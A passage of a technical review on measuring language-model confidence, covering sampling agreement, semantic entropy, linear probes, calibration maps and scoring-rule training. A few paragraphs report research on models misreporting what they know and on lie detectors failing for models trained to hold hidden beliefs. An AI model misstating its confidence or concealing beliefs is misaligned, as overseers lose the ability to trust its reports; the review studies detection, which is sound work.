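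No single temperature works for every model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four models that describe another model's hidden states in words. Agreement was best calibrated at temperatures from 1.0 to 2.0, depending on the model. Five examples with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature by matching average agreement to accuracy. But the level of the score then depends partly on those known answers, as it did when researchers calibrated stated confidence separately for each set of questions. Ten samples worked nearly as well as twenty in these tests.

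The temperature used to measure confidence may also differ from the one used to generate the answer. McCabe and colleagues sampled at 1.0 to compute the entropy and at 0.1 to get the answer they graded. This is common, but the score is then based on a more varied set of answers than the user would see.

### All the samples share a prompt

Anything in the prompt that pushes the model toward an answer pushes every sample the same way. Ding tested this by changing the order of the options in 48 multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1 each answered every question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35 percent of the questions with gpt-4.1-mini and 56 percent with gpt-4.1.

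Both models also chose option D only about 15 or 16 percent of the time, whatever it contained. Some of the agreement therefore came from the positions of the options. Shuffling the options before each sample would make this preference show up as disagreement, without requiring more samples.

### Who decides that two answers are the same?

A simple text comparison is usually enough to group answers that are numbers or option letters. For other answers, researchers often use a small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and they put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes 90 judgments on top of the ten runs.

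The score changes if the judge wrongly splits or merges answers. Suppose it puts four answers of "Uruguay" and three of "the Uruguayan team" in different groups. Agreement falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.28, although the model's answers haven't changed. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such false splits are a particular problem for short trivia answers. If the judge instead merges answers that differ in meaning, the model looks too certain.

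A large language model can also judge whether answers mean the same thing. Matta and colleagues cite audits that found this method about 94 percent accurate on short factual questions, where the usual mistake was putting wordy refusals into separate groups. The choice of grouping method may not matter much for ranking answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) replaced the implication test with a method that groups answers whose numerical representations are close together, and lost little performance.

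Answers also can't always be divided cleanly into groups with the same meaning. "About 50" may be close enough to "about 53" to count as the same answer, and "about 53" to "about 56", while "about 50" and "about 56" are too far apart. The groups then depend on which answers the software compares first.

### The same wrong answer every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all give an equivalent answer. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Semantic entropy separated right answers from ordinary errors well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse.

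This is partly true by definition, because errors selected for having no disagreement give a disagreement score almost nothing to detect. How often these self-consistent errors occur matters more. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors were much less common in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Sampling would therefore miss a larger share of the errors in bigger models.

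Ding's main study shows how large that share can be. Graduate students collected 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models, 50 per question. On graduate-level science questions, gpt-4.1 reached at least 80 percent agreement in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those majority answers were wrong. Agreement still carried some information, since roughly 65 percent of the remaining answers were wrong.

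The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-4.1 on the same questions, but its sampled answers agreed with each other less. Because the students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. Both models got 48 percent right, but average agreement was 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for gpt-4.1-mini. Some of the official answers may be wrong, which would make the models' errors look more common than they are.

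Stronger models repeat their mistakes too. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on questions from the American law school admission test. When a model missed a question, it usually chose the same wrong option in all five samples. On a set of 1,037 questions, a majority vote corrected only 18 of GPT-5's first answers.

A different model might catch some of these errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 percent of the time. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models, counting only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, each with three wrong options. The two models chose the same wrong option 50 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 38 percent expected by chance. These different methods mean that Ding's figures aren't directly comparable with the 9.6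 percent. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct if they learned the same misconception.

### Reasoning makes errors rarer and more alike

Models that reason in writing might be expected to reach wrong answers by many different routes, which would scatter their errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found the opposite. He used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else about the model, and drew eight answers to each problem. If $m$ answers to a problem are wrong and $m_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

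$$C=\sum_a\frac{m_a(m_a-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

Eight wrong answers in groups of 5, 2 and 1, for example, give $C=22/56\approx0.39$.

| Questions, Qwen3 32B | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| Graduate-level science, four options | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| Exam questions, ten options | 0.590 | 0.771 |

This chance rose with reasoning in all ten combinations of model and question set. Models make fewer errors with reasoning, and the remaining errors may come from problems where one wrong answer is especially likely. To check whether this explained the rise, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The chance still rose in all nine combinations that had enough of these problems. Many of the individual differences could be random variation, but their consistent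 direction is good evidence of an increase.

Reasoning also made the models correct more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. Majority voting therefore achieved about the same fraction of the remaining possible improvement on MATH-500 with reasoning as without it. Reasoning leaves fewer errors, but each one is harder to notice by checking whether the answers agree.

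Weighting the votes by other confidence measures doesn't seem to help much. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting them on eight models and five question sets, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. So the earlier result for gpt-4.1-nano, where weighting votes by stated confidence raised accuracy by five percentage points, may not carry over to other models.

### Training can narrow the answers without improving them

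Training that rewards right answers pushes a model's token probabilities toward 1 and makes its samples agree more, so how often they agree can stop matching how often they are right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, but that many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

When base models wrote out their reasoning on school arithmetic, their agreement was too low instead. The most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the others. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, because these models can't predict their final answer before they start reasoning. Tuned models with reasoning were also underconfident on school arithmetic, but overconfident on competition mathematics. Agreement can therefore be misleading for reasons other than narrowing.

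In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), a model trained on its own outputs for five rounds kept nearly the same accuracy (0.573 before and 0.567 after) and AUROC (0.711 before and 0.704 after). The training mostly changed the model's effective temperature, so a temperature fitted beforehand no longer calibrated its confidence. Comparing agreement among sampled answers before and after such training would therefore reveal little about whether the model had learned anything.

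Developers can also train a model to make agreement more informative. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model when its right answers agree with its other samples and when its wrong answers disagree with them. This aims to put right answers in one group and scatter the wrong ones, which agreement needs in order to work as a confidence score.

### When the question has more than one answer

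Samples can also disagree when the model has all the information it needs. If someone asks who won the World Cup in 2019, the United States (women's football), South Africa (men's rugby) and England (men's cricket) are all correct. The entropy may be high because the question is ambiguous. The same happens with open questions, which have many correct answers, such as a request to name any country in Africa. McCabe and colleagues built a test set in which one question has 722 acceptable answers.

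Nan and colleagues tried to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge by having a second model read ten answers and explain why they differed. For "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?", some answers gave Robert Borden, who left office that July, and others gave his successor, Arthur Meighen. The second model then labeled the cause as an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both. To test the labels, Nan and colleagues clarified the questions and sampled again.

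| Questions and model | Fall in entropy, labeled ambiguous | Fall in entropy, labeled knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous trivia, Llama 3 8B | 37% | 24% |
| Ambiguous trivia, GPT-3.5 | 42% | 30% |
| School science, Llama 3 8B | 67% | 52% |
| School science, GPT-3.5 | 28% | 24% |

Clarification reduced entropy most for questions labeled ambiguous, which supports the method. But the differences between labels are only 4 to 15 percentage points, and entropy also fell a lot for questions labeled as knowledge gaps. Clarification probably didn't cause all of each drop. Nan and colleagues selected questions whose first ten answers had high entropy, so a second set of ten would tend to have lower entropy even if the question stayed the same. Sampling ten more answers to the original question would have shown the size of this effect.

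### Can one sample affect another?

Each sampling run starts from the same text, and nothing from one run carries over to the next, so repeated sampling can't change the model's belief about the question.

When answers are sampled in a single conversation, each one depends on those before it. Once the model has answered "Uruguay", the second answer has the probability $P(a_2\mid x,a_1)$ instead of $P(a_2\mid x)$, where $x$ is the question and $a_1$ the first answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models put more confidence in an answer that appears in their own turn. Gemma 3 12B changed its choice much less often when that choice was visible to it. Repeating the question in one conversation would therefore probably produce too much agreement, while asking for ten different answers would produce too little.

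Dependence also makes the sample less informative. If the answers have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

If the answers have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them give an estimate about as precise as two independent answers would. Even a precise estimate would describe what the model says after seeing its earlier answers, which isn't what the researcher set out to measure.

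### Long answers and agents

Two long answers can agree on almost everything and still differ somewhere. Suppose each of 20 claims has a 95 percent chance of matching between two answers, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 match is 36 percent. A strict judge would put most answers in separate groups, and a lenient one might overlook the single claim that matters. Comparing the answers claim by claim avoids having to choose how strict the judge should be, but someone then has to decide what counts as a claim, and the comparison produces a score for each claim instead of one for the whole answer.

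The number of answers that must be generated limits what researchers can check. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), which tests confidence measures on long scientific answers, does not include a full temperature comparison because each additional temperature would have required generating another 685,000 answers.

An agent's runs are even harder to compare. Two runs may reach the same result by different steps, or take nearly the same steps until one deletes the wrong file. Sampling only the next action takes less compute, but the samples all share the same history and can agree despite an earlier mistake. For example, if the agent opened the wrong document at step 3, ten samples at step 4 may agree on what to do with that document.

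Lin and colleagues point out that calibrated confidence in each step isn't enough to calculate the chance that the whole task succeeds, because errors at different steps are correlated. Suppose an agent gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the task 35 percent of the time. If they all occur in the same runs, it completes the task 90 percent of the time. Measuring agreement on the outcome requires running the whole task repeatedly, which may require a simulated environment if the agent can send emails or spend money.

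## Does a linear probe read the model's confidence or something else?

A linear probe learns to predict its training labels. If those labels mark answers as right or wrong, the probe estimates the chance that an answer is correct, which may differ from the model's own confidence. Such probes are often better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. But they partly detect how hard the question is, and few experiments have tested whether the model itself uses the information the probe detects.

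### The labels decide what the probe measures

Each hidden state that the researcher saves for training comes from one layer and one token position, and gets a label $y$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researcher usually rescales each number in the hidden state to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives $\tilde h$, and then fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in

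$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\tilde h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to lower the same kind of penalty that keeps base models calibrated, so $p$ moves towards the share of similar cases with the label 1. The language model doesn't change. The researcher repeats the procedure at several layers, picks the best layer on a second set of questions and reports the results on a third.

Suppose the hidden state for the World Cup question has only two numbers, 0.5 and 3. The first rises with the chance that the answer is right, and the second with the model's tendency to write high percentages. A probe trained on correctness would put its weight on the first number and give $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 0.62. A probe trained on stated confidence would put its weight on the second and give 0.95. Both outputs would be correct, because the probes measure different things. Ghosh and colleagues trained a probe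 to measure a third quantity, the disagreement among sampled answers.

Copying the hidden state doesn't disturb the computation, so a probe can't change the answer the way an early confidence request can. But the prompt and the token position affect what the hidden state contains, and a badly chosen position can mislead. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that an earlier version of the work used hidden states from just before the final answer line and presented the result as a prediction made before the answer. An audit then showed that 56 percent of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning, so the probe may have been checking a finished answer instead of predicting one.

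### Better calibrated, but on whose labels?

In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues reported some of the best results for probes. They tested the forecasting model from their temperature experiment and two general models from the GLM family.

| Model | Probe ECE | Stated ECE | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
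| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The forecasting model was overconfident when its stated confidence was high. It was right 70 percent of the time when it stated about 93 percent confidence, and 44 percent of the time when it stated about 75 percent. The probe corrected this overconfidence, but its AUROC was no higher, meaning that it was no better at distinguishing right forecasts from wrong ones.

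The comparison of ECEs also gives the probe an advantage, because the probe was trained on forecasts with known outcomes, about 12,000 for each GLM model, while the stated confidence was left unadjusted. In a separate test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues adjusted the stated confidence to fit known answers too. For a Qwen3 model trained to state calibrated confidence, the adjusted scores had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe was still better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probability, the best alternative.

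The probes also ranked the two GLM models' forecasts better than stated confidence did. For GLM-4.7-Flash, part of this advantage may come from draft answers in the reasoning. On the 423 usable forecasts whose reasoning contained no draft answer, the AUROC gap was 0.055, which could be due to chance. For GLM-4.5-Air, the gap was still 0.110 after Sarfati and colleagues removed forecasts whose reasoning already gave a probability.

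The probe for the forecasting model isn't strictly linear, because it uses products of activations to measure how they vary together. The GLM-4.7-Flash probe is linear and uses the average hidden state over the prompt and reasoning.

### Accuracy and stated confidence point in different directions

The weights of a linear probe define a direction, and moving the hidden state in that direction raises the probe's score. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for accuracy and stated confidence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To measure accuracy, they had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. For stated confidence, they asked the model how sure it was of answering correctly, without asking for the answer. In Qwen2.5 7B,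 the probes explained up to 55 percent of the variation in accuracy on new questions and up to 85 percent of the variation in stated confidence.

Miao and Ungar then computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, −1 means they are opposite, and 0 means they are at right angles. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the directions were nearly at right angles. This model's hidden state has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity about 0.02 above or below 0. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy that it doesn't express, which would make its stated confidence a misreport.

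Orthogonal weights can still produce related scores, however, because the numbers in a hidden state often rise and fall together. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the correlation between the two scores is

$$\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top\Sigma u)(v^\top\Sigma v)}}$$

Suppose two numbers in the hidden state have a correlation of 0.8. If one probe uses only the first number and the other uses only the second, their directions are orthogonal, but their scores still have a correlation of 0.8. Miao and Ungar's two probes were also trained on different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

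The result changes with the method and the prompt. Miao and Ungar also computed each direction as the difference between the average hidden states of high and low cases. The similarity between these directions rose as high as 0.26 with the prompt that asked only for confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt that asked for both an answer and a confidence score. They attribute this reversal to the model's reasoning. But they say they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instructions in the prompt seem a more likely cause.

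They also tested whether the confidence direction affects the confidence the model states. Without steering, Llama's stated confidence on mathematics problems averaged 45 percent. Adding the direction to the hidden states raised it to 86 percent, and subtracting it lowered it to 18 percent. They didn't run this test on the accuracy direction, so the probe is the only evidence for the claim that the model "knows" its accuracy.

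### Could the probe just recognize hard questions?

Miao and Ungar's accuracy measure gives each question a single number, so a probe could do well by learning which questions are hard. A model may process a question about an obscure village differently from one about Paris without representing how likely it is to answer either one correctly.

To test what the probe reads, Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier on the same labels as the probe. The classifier counts how often each word appears in a question and gives rare words more weight. For each combination of model and question set, they looked for the earliest layer where the probe was informative, meaning it had an AUROC of at least 0.65 there and at the next depth they tested. At that layer, the classifier matched or beat the probe in 9 of 11 factual-recall combinations. In 9 of the 11, the earliest informative layer was layer 1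 or 2, only 5 percent of the way through the network. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that such an early signal isn't evidence that the network has computed anything about whether it can recall the answer.

The table gives the AUROCs for their largest instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5 7B.

| Questions | Probe, earliest informative layer | Probe, best layer | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, popular subjects | 0.796 | 0.879 | 0.838 |
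| Trivia, obscure subjects | 0.697 | 0.863 | 0.788 |
| Hard factual questions | 0.729 | 0.853 | 0.802 |
| School arithmetic | 0.659 | 0.718 | 0.627 |

At its best layer, the probe beat the word counts in all 11 factual-recall combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13. Choosing the best of 21 depths exaggerates this lead a little. On school arithmetic, the word counts did poorly, and the probes became informative only 30 to 60 percent of the way through the network. On these problems, the hidden states seem to contain something that the choice of words doesn't reveal.

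Difficulty could also explain much of the forecasting result. Probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned, had an AUROC of about 0.76. The test included ten answers per question, and all ten shared those hidden states, so these probes could not distinguish between answers to the same question. The probe that Sarfati and colleagues chose, which also used the reasoning, did no better. The forecasting model was right about 90 percent of the time when the news articles in its prompt contained the answer, and about 30 percent of the time when they didn't. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting whether the articles contained the answer. That would be a sensible basis for confidence, but anyone who could read the articles could use it without a probe.

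Comparing two answers to the same question removes this problem, because the difficulty is the same for both. Kirin tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers four times. The probe used the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from answers that hadn't yet stated a conclusion. On one set of logic questions, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probability. On another 1,164 questions, token probability combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. But in pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs.

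So the probe detected more than difficulty, at least on these logic questions. The signal was strongest for wrong answers that would state their conclusion first, so it may partly reflect how soon a conclusion was coming. A language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, which means much of the information was also in the visible text.

Other studies find that probes have only a small lead over good baselines. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.81, while a classifier using 11 features of the written reasoning, such as the number of sentences, reached 0.77 or 0.78. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict when a model would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat word counts by 0.11, but its lead of 0.033 over an entropy-based measure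 could be due to chance.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most three percentage points over features of the prompt. Its explanation is that correctness depends on the world, and the model may not represent it at all. The paper contrasts this with the choice to refuse a question or make up an answer, which the hidden states must contain because the model itself makes that choice.

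### What the controls can rule out

Ghosh and colleagues trained each probe on at most 300 questions, although the hidden states had between 896 and 3,584 dimensions. A probe with more weights than training questions can usually fit its training labels perfectly even if they are random, so only results on new questions can show whether it learned a real pattern.

Researchers can also shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which should then do no better than chance on new questions. If it does better, the test is flawed, for example because some test questions are near-copies of training questions. Sarfati and colleagues' probes scored near chance with shuffled labels. But this control doesn't rule out difficulty as an explanation, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and how hard the questions are.

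As a check, Ghosh and colleagues also probed the input to the first layer. At the last token of the prompt, that input contains nothing specific to the question, so the probe's AUROC should be about 0.5. It was 0.634 in one combination, which they dropped.

Answers to the same question should also all go in the same set, either training or test. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model overstated its results partly because it split such answers between the two sets.

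A test on a different kind of question is harder for a probe to pass. On two news sources unlike the training data, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on one and 0.140 on the other. Stated confidence did worse on both, with ECEs of 0.089 and 0.178 respectively.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes on negated scientific facts. The probes were small neural networks trained to tell true sentences from false ones. At first they did worse than guessing, and adding negated sentences about companies to the training data raised their accuracy only to 53 to 60 percent. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe may learn a property that happens to match truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed".

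Testing a probe on a model whose beliefs researchers already know would be closer to the economists' experiments with induced probabilities. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and used the models' written reasoning to check those beliefs. Lie detectors based on hidden states worked better in more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but they did much worse on the 13 trained models. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

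None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe detects. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes as expected. Kirin steered the model along directions taken from probes, but the answers didn't improve. The model may still use the information, since a different steering method or strength might have worked.

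### A detected error doesn't predict a wrong answer

A linear probe can detect an error almost perfectly and still not predict how the model will respond to it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. Some wrong answers were off by one, some were ten times too large, and others used the wrong unit or operation. They trained a linear probe that could tell the corrupted problems from the originals.

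At its best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.98 in all five model setups. When Goel and colleagues left one type of error out of the training data, the probe still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91, so it had learned more than what particular mistakes look like. The best measure based on token probabilities reached only 0.694. When asked for their confidence, the models almost always gave very high or very low scores, and their answers were wrong about as often with high scores as with low ones.

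Goel and colleagues then asked whether the same probe score predicted which errors would lead to a wrong final answer. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.

The test's design partly explains this result. The probe learned to detect errors, and every problem in this comparison contained one, so its scores were probably all high. A probe trained to predict the final outcome might do better. The figures are also imprecise, because the models without extended reasoning solved only 23 to 31 percent of the original problems, and an inserted error can't spoil an answer that was already wrong.

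Another experiment gives better evidence that detecting the error isn't enough. When Goel and colleagues had the models redo the corrupted step, the share of problems that the probe flagged fell from at least 96 percent to between 32 and 39 percent, but the models didn't get more answers right. The researchers infer that whatever the probe detects may not be the main cause of the wrong answers. Because they changed the text rather than the hidden state, they claim only that the information is present, not that the models use it.

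### What happens to the probe in a conversation

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested whether a linear probe still tracks correctness after the user replies. Tran trained the probe on a model's first answers, labeled as correct or incorrect, and kept it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. The user then asked for the answer again, agreed with it, or called it wrong and suggested another.

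In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 7B answered 200 trivia questions. When the user only asked again, no wrong answer became right, but the probe's average score for the answers that stayed wrong rose by 0.38. On questions left out of the probe's training, the score still rose by 0.32. Overfitting may account for much of the 0.38 rise, because the probe fit its training questions so well that wrong answers started near 0 and could only go up.

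The score also rose when the model switched to a correct answer suggested by the user, and fell when it gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps, not the truth. But a correctness probe should also rise when an answer becomes right and fall when it becomes wrong, so only the rise for answers that stayed wrong is evidence against reading the score as an estimate of correctness.

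Tran compared the probe with three other measures before and after the user tried to persuade the model of a plausible wrong answer. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Measure | First answer | After persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token probability (geometric mean) | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Linear probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

The probe lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, while P(True) lost none. The model must therefore still have had information about which answers were right, but the old probe no longer detected it. A probe trained on answers from later in the conversation might have. Anyone who wants to monitor a chat system with a probe should train and test it on whole conversations as well as first answers.

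Llama 3 8B gave similar results, but the pattern didn't hold in Mistral 7B or Phi-4, where the score for answers that stayed wrong dropped on questions left out of training. Tran also didn't alter any hidden states, so the experiment can't show whether the state the probe detects helps keep the answer from changing.

### When does an internal state count as a belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann use a story about stock prices to explain why an accurate probe may not reveal what a model believes. A person whose uncle's predictions are nearly always wrong forecasts the opposite and does very well. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice but aren't his beliefs, since he buys stocks according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe learns whatever weights best predict the labels from a hidden state, whether or not the model uses the information that way.

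This is why accuracy is only one of the four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief. They treat all four as matters of degree. They test accuracy only on questions where the model should know the answer, because a representation of belief must allow for mistakes on other questions.

Coherence, another of the conditions, isn't enough by itself either. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a way to train a probe without correctness labels. If $p^+$ is the probe's score for a sentence and $p^-$ its score for the negated sentence, training minimizes

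$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term makes the two scores add up to 1, and the second pushes them towards 0 and 1. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on simple sentences, the probe satisfied both conditions almost perfectly, but its accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent. It had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, it gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035.

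There is also some evidence against a single representation of truth that works for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that even closely related kinds of statements, such as plain and negated sentences about cities, can have different truth directions.

In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the direction trained on accuracy predicts how often the model is right, but nobody showed that the model uses it. The direction for stated confidence changes what the model reports but predicts accuracy poorly. There is better evidence that Gemma uses its stored confidence state, since steering that state changed the reported confidence, but this doesn't show that the state estimates correctness well. For now, a successful correctness probe is better described as a way to predict errors than as a reading of the model's confidence. A probe that recognizes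 hard questions is still useful for deciding which answers to check.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief also has to stay stable over a conversation. If it does, a probe needs to work after the user replies, but Tran's probe became much less accurate after the user replied.

It's also possible to look for beliefs without using hidden states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* treats a belief as one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 that should predict a model's responses to many different prompts. For a yes-or-no decision, the model's chance of choosing "yes" follows

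$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes})=\alpha+\beta\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where $\text{logit}(z)=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the model responds to that particular prompt. The researchers used 16 prompts about patients who might have kidney disease, players' secret roles in the game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They estimated $z$ from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 percent of pairs in the right order, and the probabilities these models stated were relatively good measures of $z$.

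This result is more favorable to stated confidence than the experiments on small models were, but the prompts were about patients, players and experiments, not about whether the model's own answers were right. The method also can't show where in the network the belief is, or whether a probe would find it.

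## Do corrections repair the report or only rescale it?

Some corrections only rescale confidence, turning every "95 percent" into the same lower number and leaving the answers ranked in the same order. Training a model on a scoring rule, or on the output of its own probe, can also change which answers get high confidence, though the gains are usually smaller on unfamiliar tasks. Such training still misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. After such training, agreement between the model's stated confidence and a probe is also weaker evidence that either is right.

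### A map can't change the order

A researcher who knows how often answers were right at each level of confidence can build a function $g$ that converts each score $c$ into a new score $g(c)$. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Both need some answers already marked right or wrong, and neither changes the model.

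If $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(c_1)>g(c_2)$ exactly when $c_1>c_2$, so $g$ can't change the AUROC. Here are four invented answers:

| | Correct? | Stated confidence | After a map | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | Yes | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Answer B | No | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Answer C | No | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Answer D | No | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| ECE | | 0.65 | 0 | 0.23 |
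| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Brier score | | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The map turns 0.95 into 0.50 because half of the answers with that score were right, and 0.85 into 0 because none were. This removes all the calibration error, but answers A and B started with the same score, so they must still have the same score afterward. To separate them, a correction needs more information about the answers, such as the model's hidden state. The re-ranked scores have a worse ECE than the mapped ones but a better Brier score.

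Xi and colleagues fitted an isotonic map to the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, on TriviaQA. The ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013 and the AUROC stayed at 0.825.

Rescaling can also remove most of the apparent difference between two measures. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared two probes with four output-based measures. After Platt scaling, the linear probe had the best Brier score, 0.184, but the best output-based measure was only 0.003 worse.

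### Why a map stops working

A map records how often answers with a given score were right under the conditions where the researcher fitted it. If the questions get harder but the model's scores stay at 95 percent, the map is wrong. Qwen3-14B got 73 percent of the TriviaQA questions right but averaged only 26 percent on three other sets of factual questions. With the map fitted on TriviaQA, its ECE on those sets was 0.274, about half the error of the raw scores but about 20 times the error on TriviaQA.

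A map can become inaccurate when the prompt changes, even if the questions stay the same. Suppose different wording makes the model say 0.85 instead of 0.95 for answers A and B. The map then gives both a confidence of zero, although one of them is right.

Changing the order of the answer and the confidence score can have a large effect. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer. When the model gave its answer first, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.147 and an AUROC of 0.62. When it gave its confidence first, the ECE was 0.529 and the AUROC 0.71, so the ranking improved but calibration got much worse.

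The model got 71 percent of these questions right in the first format. If its accuracy was similar in the second format, overconfidence could account for at most 0.29 of the ECE, and many of the scores must have been too low. A map that lowers scores, as most overconfident models need, would have made those scores worse. Miao and Ungar found opposed directions, which suggests that a new prompt might reverse the relationship between stated confidence and accuracy. If it does, no increasing map can fix the scores.

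### Why a scoring rule favors the true probability

Training can change how the model produces the number in the first place. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $c$, the expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=c^2-2pc+p=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, and the squared term is zero only when $c=p$. The chance of winning under the binarized scoring rule is one minus this penalty, so the same report is best under both the economists' payment scheme and this training method. But the students had to work out the best report from a description of the payoffs, whereas training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty.

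The $p$ in this formula depends on what information the model's hidden state contains about the answer. If nothing in that state separates right answers from wrong ones, the model's best report is its overall accuracy every time.

A language model writes its confidence as tokens, so ConfTuner, the method that Li and colleagues propose, averages the penalty over the scores the model might have written. If $q_i$ is the probability of writing $i$ percent, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

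$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

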